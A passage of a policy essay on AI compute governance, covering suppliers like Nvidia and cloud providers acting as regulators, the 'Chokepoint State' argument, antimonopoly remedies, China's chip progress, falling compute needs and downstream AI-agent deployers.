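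A supplier with a stake in a developer has less reason to cut it off. If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon also has a reason to serve Anthropic before a newcomer when chips are scarce. But a stake doesn't guarantee loyalty, since Amazon's chief executive told officials about the weakness in Fable 5.

Cloud providers can also cut off customers under their terms of service. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its hosting over violent posts, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the hosting. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

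Neither customer was training a frontier model, and a large developer would have more bargaining power than Parler did. Microsoft began its review only after the newspaper's report, and said it had not looked at the customer's data. A provider can easily see how many chips a customer is using but may not know what the customer is doing with them.

Nvidia has gone furthest in acting like a regulator. In the summer of 2026, before the government's new rule, it told cloud providers that they had to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Sales staff delivered this requirement verbally, according to a Financial Times report described in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. This year, Nvidia also more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips.

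In December Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for government audits. Providers in Southeast Asia reportedly already had to use it to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips.

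This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, except that the company collects the information first. Nvidia has become a regulatory intermediary between the Commerce Department and hundreds of buyers that American inspectors couldn't easily visit. It is well suited to this role because it knows its own chips and can refuse to sell more to a customer that cheats. But it also profits from every sale, so it has a reason not to check buyers too closely unless it expects the government to punish it.

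So far the system covers just over 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or about a ninth of the number the Commerce Department approved for China in six months. Nvidia has not said how it will punish customers that fail to comply. They have a large financial incentive to cheat, since a rack of B300 chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China, reportedly sold there for $2.8 million in October and costs about $600,000 elsewhere.

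A buyer also has less protection when Nvidia turns it away than when the government does. The Commerce Department publishes its rules and hears appeals from companies it refuses a licence. The São Paulo start-up could read the November rule and apply for a licence, but Nvidia wouldn't have to explain why it preferred another customer.

### The chokepoint state

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the White House and the leading firms can strengthen each other rather than gain power at each other's expense. A government that controls access to something everyone needs can reward its allies, punish its enemies and set rules without going through Congress. Firms close to the government gain protection from competitors. The article calls this way of governing the "Chokepoint State".

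The article applies the argument to the June executive order on frontier models. The order doesn't define the "trusted partners" that get a new model early or say how long early access may last, so the government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. Only the government and AI developers design the framework, so the leading firms help to write rules that may keep newcomers out. The article warns that making the process mandatory would lock in this arrangement.

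Events since June support part of this argument. The government decided which companies could use GPT-5.6 first, kept its framework secret and pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Under the November rule, American companies can get chips in Brazil more easily than Brazilian companies can.

Other events fit the argument less well. Less than two weeks after the order, the administration forced Anthropic, one of the leading firms, to withdraw its best models. The argument would be untestable if its defenders explained this by saying that Anthropic was an enemy and Nvidia an ally, because every favour and every punishment would then count as support. The November rule is a better test because it hurt the sales of a favoured company. The administration issued it while Nvidia was in crisis. A week later, Nvidia's board brought back Huang, its chief executive, under pressure from Trump, so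 Huang's closeness to the president helped him more than it helped Nvidia's customers in Asia.

Antimonopoly scholars think governments should reduce this concentration instead of using it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposes applying rules that the United States has long used for railways, banks and telephone networks. A government could bar a company that controls one layer of the supply chain from competing in another. It could also require cloud providers to serve customers on equal terms, or build a public alternative to them.

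Among these remedies, only those that created more chip designers or manufacturers would conflict with compute governance, which works best when there are few companies to watch. More companies would then have to refuse a dangerous newcomer to stop it. If Amazon had to sell its stake in Anthropic, the number of cloud providers would stay the same and the government would be just as able to regulate them. A duty to serve everyone equally could still allow a provider to refuse customers that failed a published safety test.

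Even with more competition, a law could bind ten American chip designers as well as it binds four. Competition would weaken informal pressure more than legal authority, because a president can call one chief executive much more easily than ten. It would also take a long time to develop, because new chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and no American court can break up ASML or TSMC.

### How long control over chips will last

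A new competitor weakens a supplier, but it doesn't always weaken the government that has authority over that supplier. Google now sells its own AI chips to other data-centre operators, which gives them an alternative to Nvidia. But Google, like Nvidia, is American and relies on TSMC and the large memory companies, so its chips do little to reduce the US government's power.

Chinese suppliers could make the supply chain less concentrated. CXMT's revenue from memory grew by 716 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to Herald Business, and it plans to raise money to expand. SMIC's sales grew by 20 percent in one quarter. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip. American controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from these suppliers, so using a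 chokepoint also encourages others to find a way around it.

China's compute gap is still wide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Its chips also use more energy for the same work, but China has plenty of energy, so that is not the obstacle. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, from the news site TechNode, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to serve much of the live traffic for one of its models. Serving a model on Huawei chips is easier than replacing Nvidia's chips in a frontier training run.

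More efficient training may be a bigger problem for the November rule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. Training a model as capable as Larch would take about 19,000 H100s for three months today. If that trend continued, it would take about 3,200 in a year and 540 in two years, falling below the rule's limit of 750 chips after about 22 months.

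This example may exaggerate how quickly the control weakens. Companies keep some of their best methods secret, so a newcomer might not benefit from all the improvement. The most capable models of 2028 will also be better than Larch, and a developer with many more chips can use the same improvements to build them. Control over chips may therefore continue to affect who leads, even as it becomes less effective at keeping a particular dangerous ability from others. Limiting access to dangerous abilities matters more for preventing biological weapons, for example, because a dangerous model remains dangerous when a better one appears.

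The training restriction does not stop anyone from using a model whose weights are published. Users need only enough chips to run it, which may be a small fraction of what its developer used to train it. The November rule even removed the Biden administration's unenforced control on exporting the weights of some closed models.

In October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 of its own AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would face simpler licensing.

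These controls would give China's government more power over Chinese developers, including some power over whether they published future models. They would do little to recover models that people abroad had already downloaded. If both governments restricted what their companies could export, countries such as Brazil would be less able to escape dependence on one by turning to the other. García-Herrero and Dutta propose that such countries pool enough computing power to keep essential services running if a supplier cut them off. That would take far less than building a complete supply chain, but a shared data centre would still depend on a chip supplier.

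### Companies that deploy AI agents

Control over chips also gives little influence over what happens after training. Simons and colleagues argue that many companies downstream of the developers now determine how the risks of AI agents reach society. A deployer chooses which tasks an agent performs, which tools it can use, and how much it may do without asking. These choices don't require a large training run, so the chokepoints that make frontier training governable are less useful for governing them.

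The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much risk comes from deployers' choices and how much from the model. It develops indicators of whether a company makes society better able to withstand failures, and tries them on Microsoft's public documents. Microsoft is an odd example for a claim about decentralised power because it is the second-largest cloud provider.

Many deployers are less independent than they seem. If a hospital's scheduling agent uses the model Larch through the developer's servers, the developer can change the model, limit its use or switch it off. The hospital would have much more freedom if it ran a downloaded model on its own machines. In either case, the hospital decides whether the agent may cancel an operation without asking a doctor, and regulators can't learn what it decided by counting chips.
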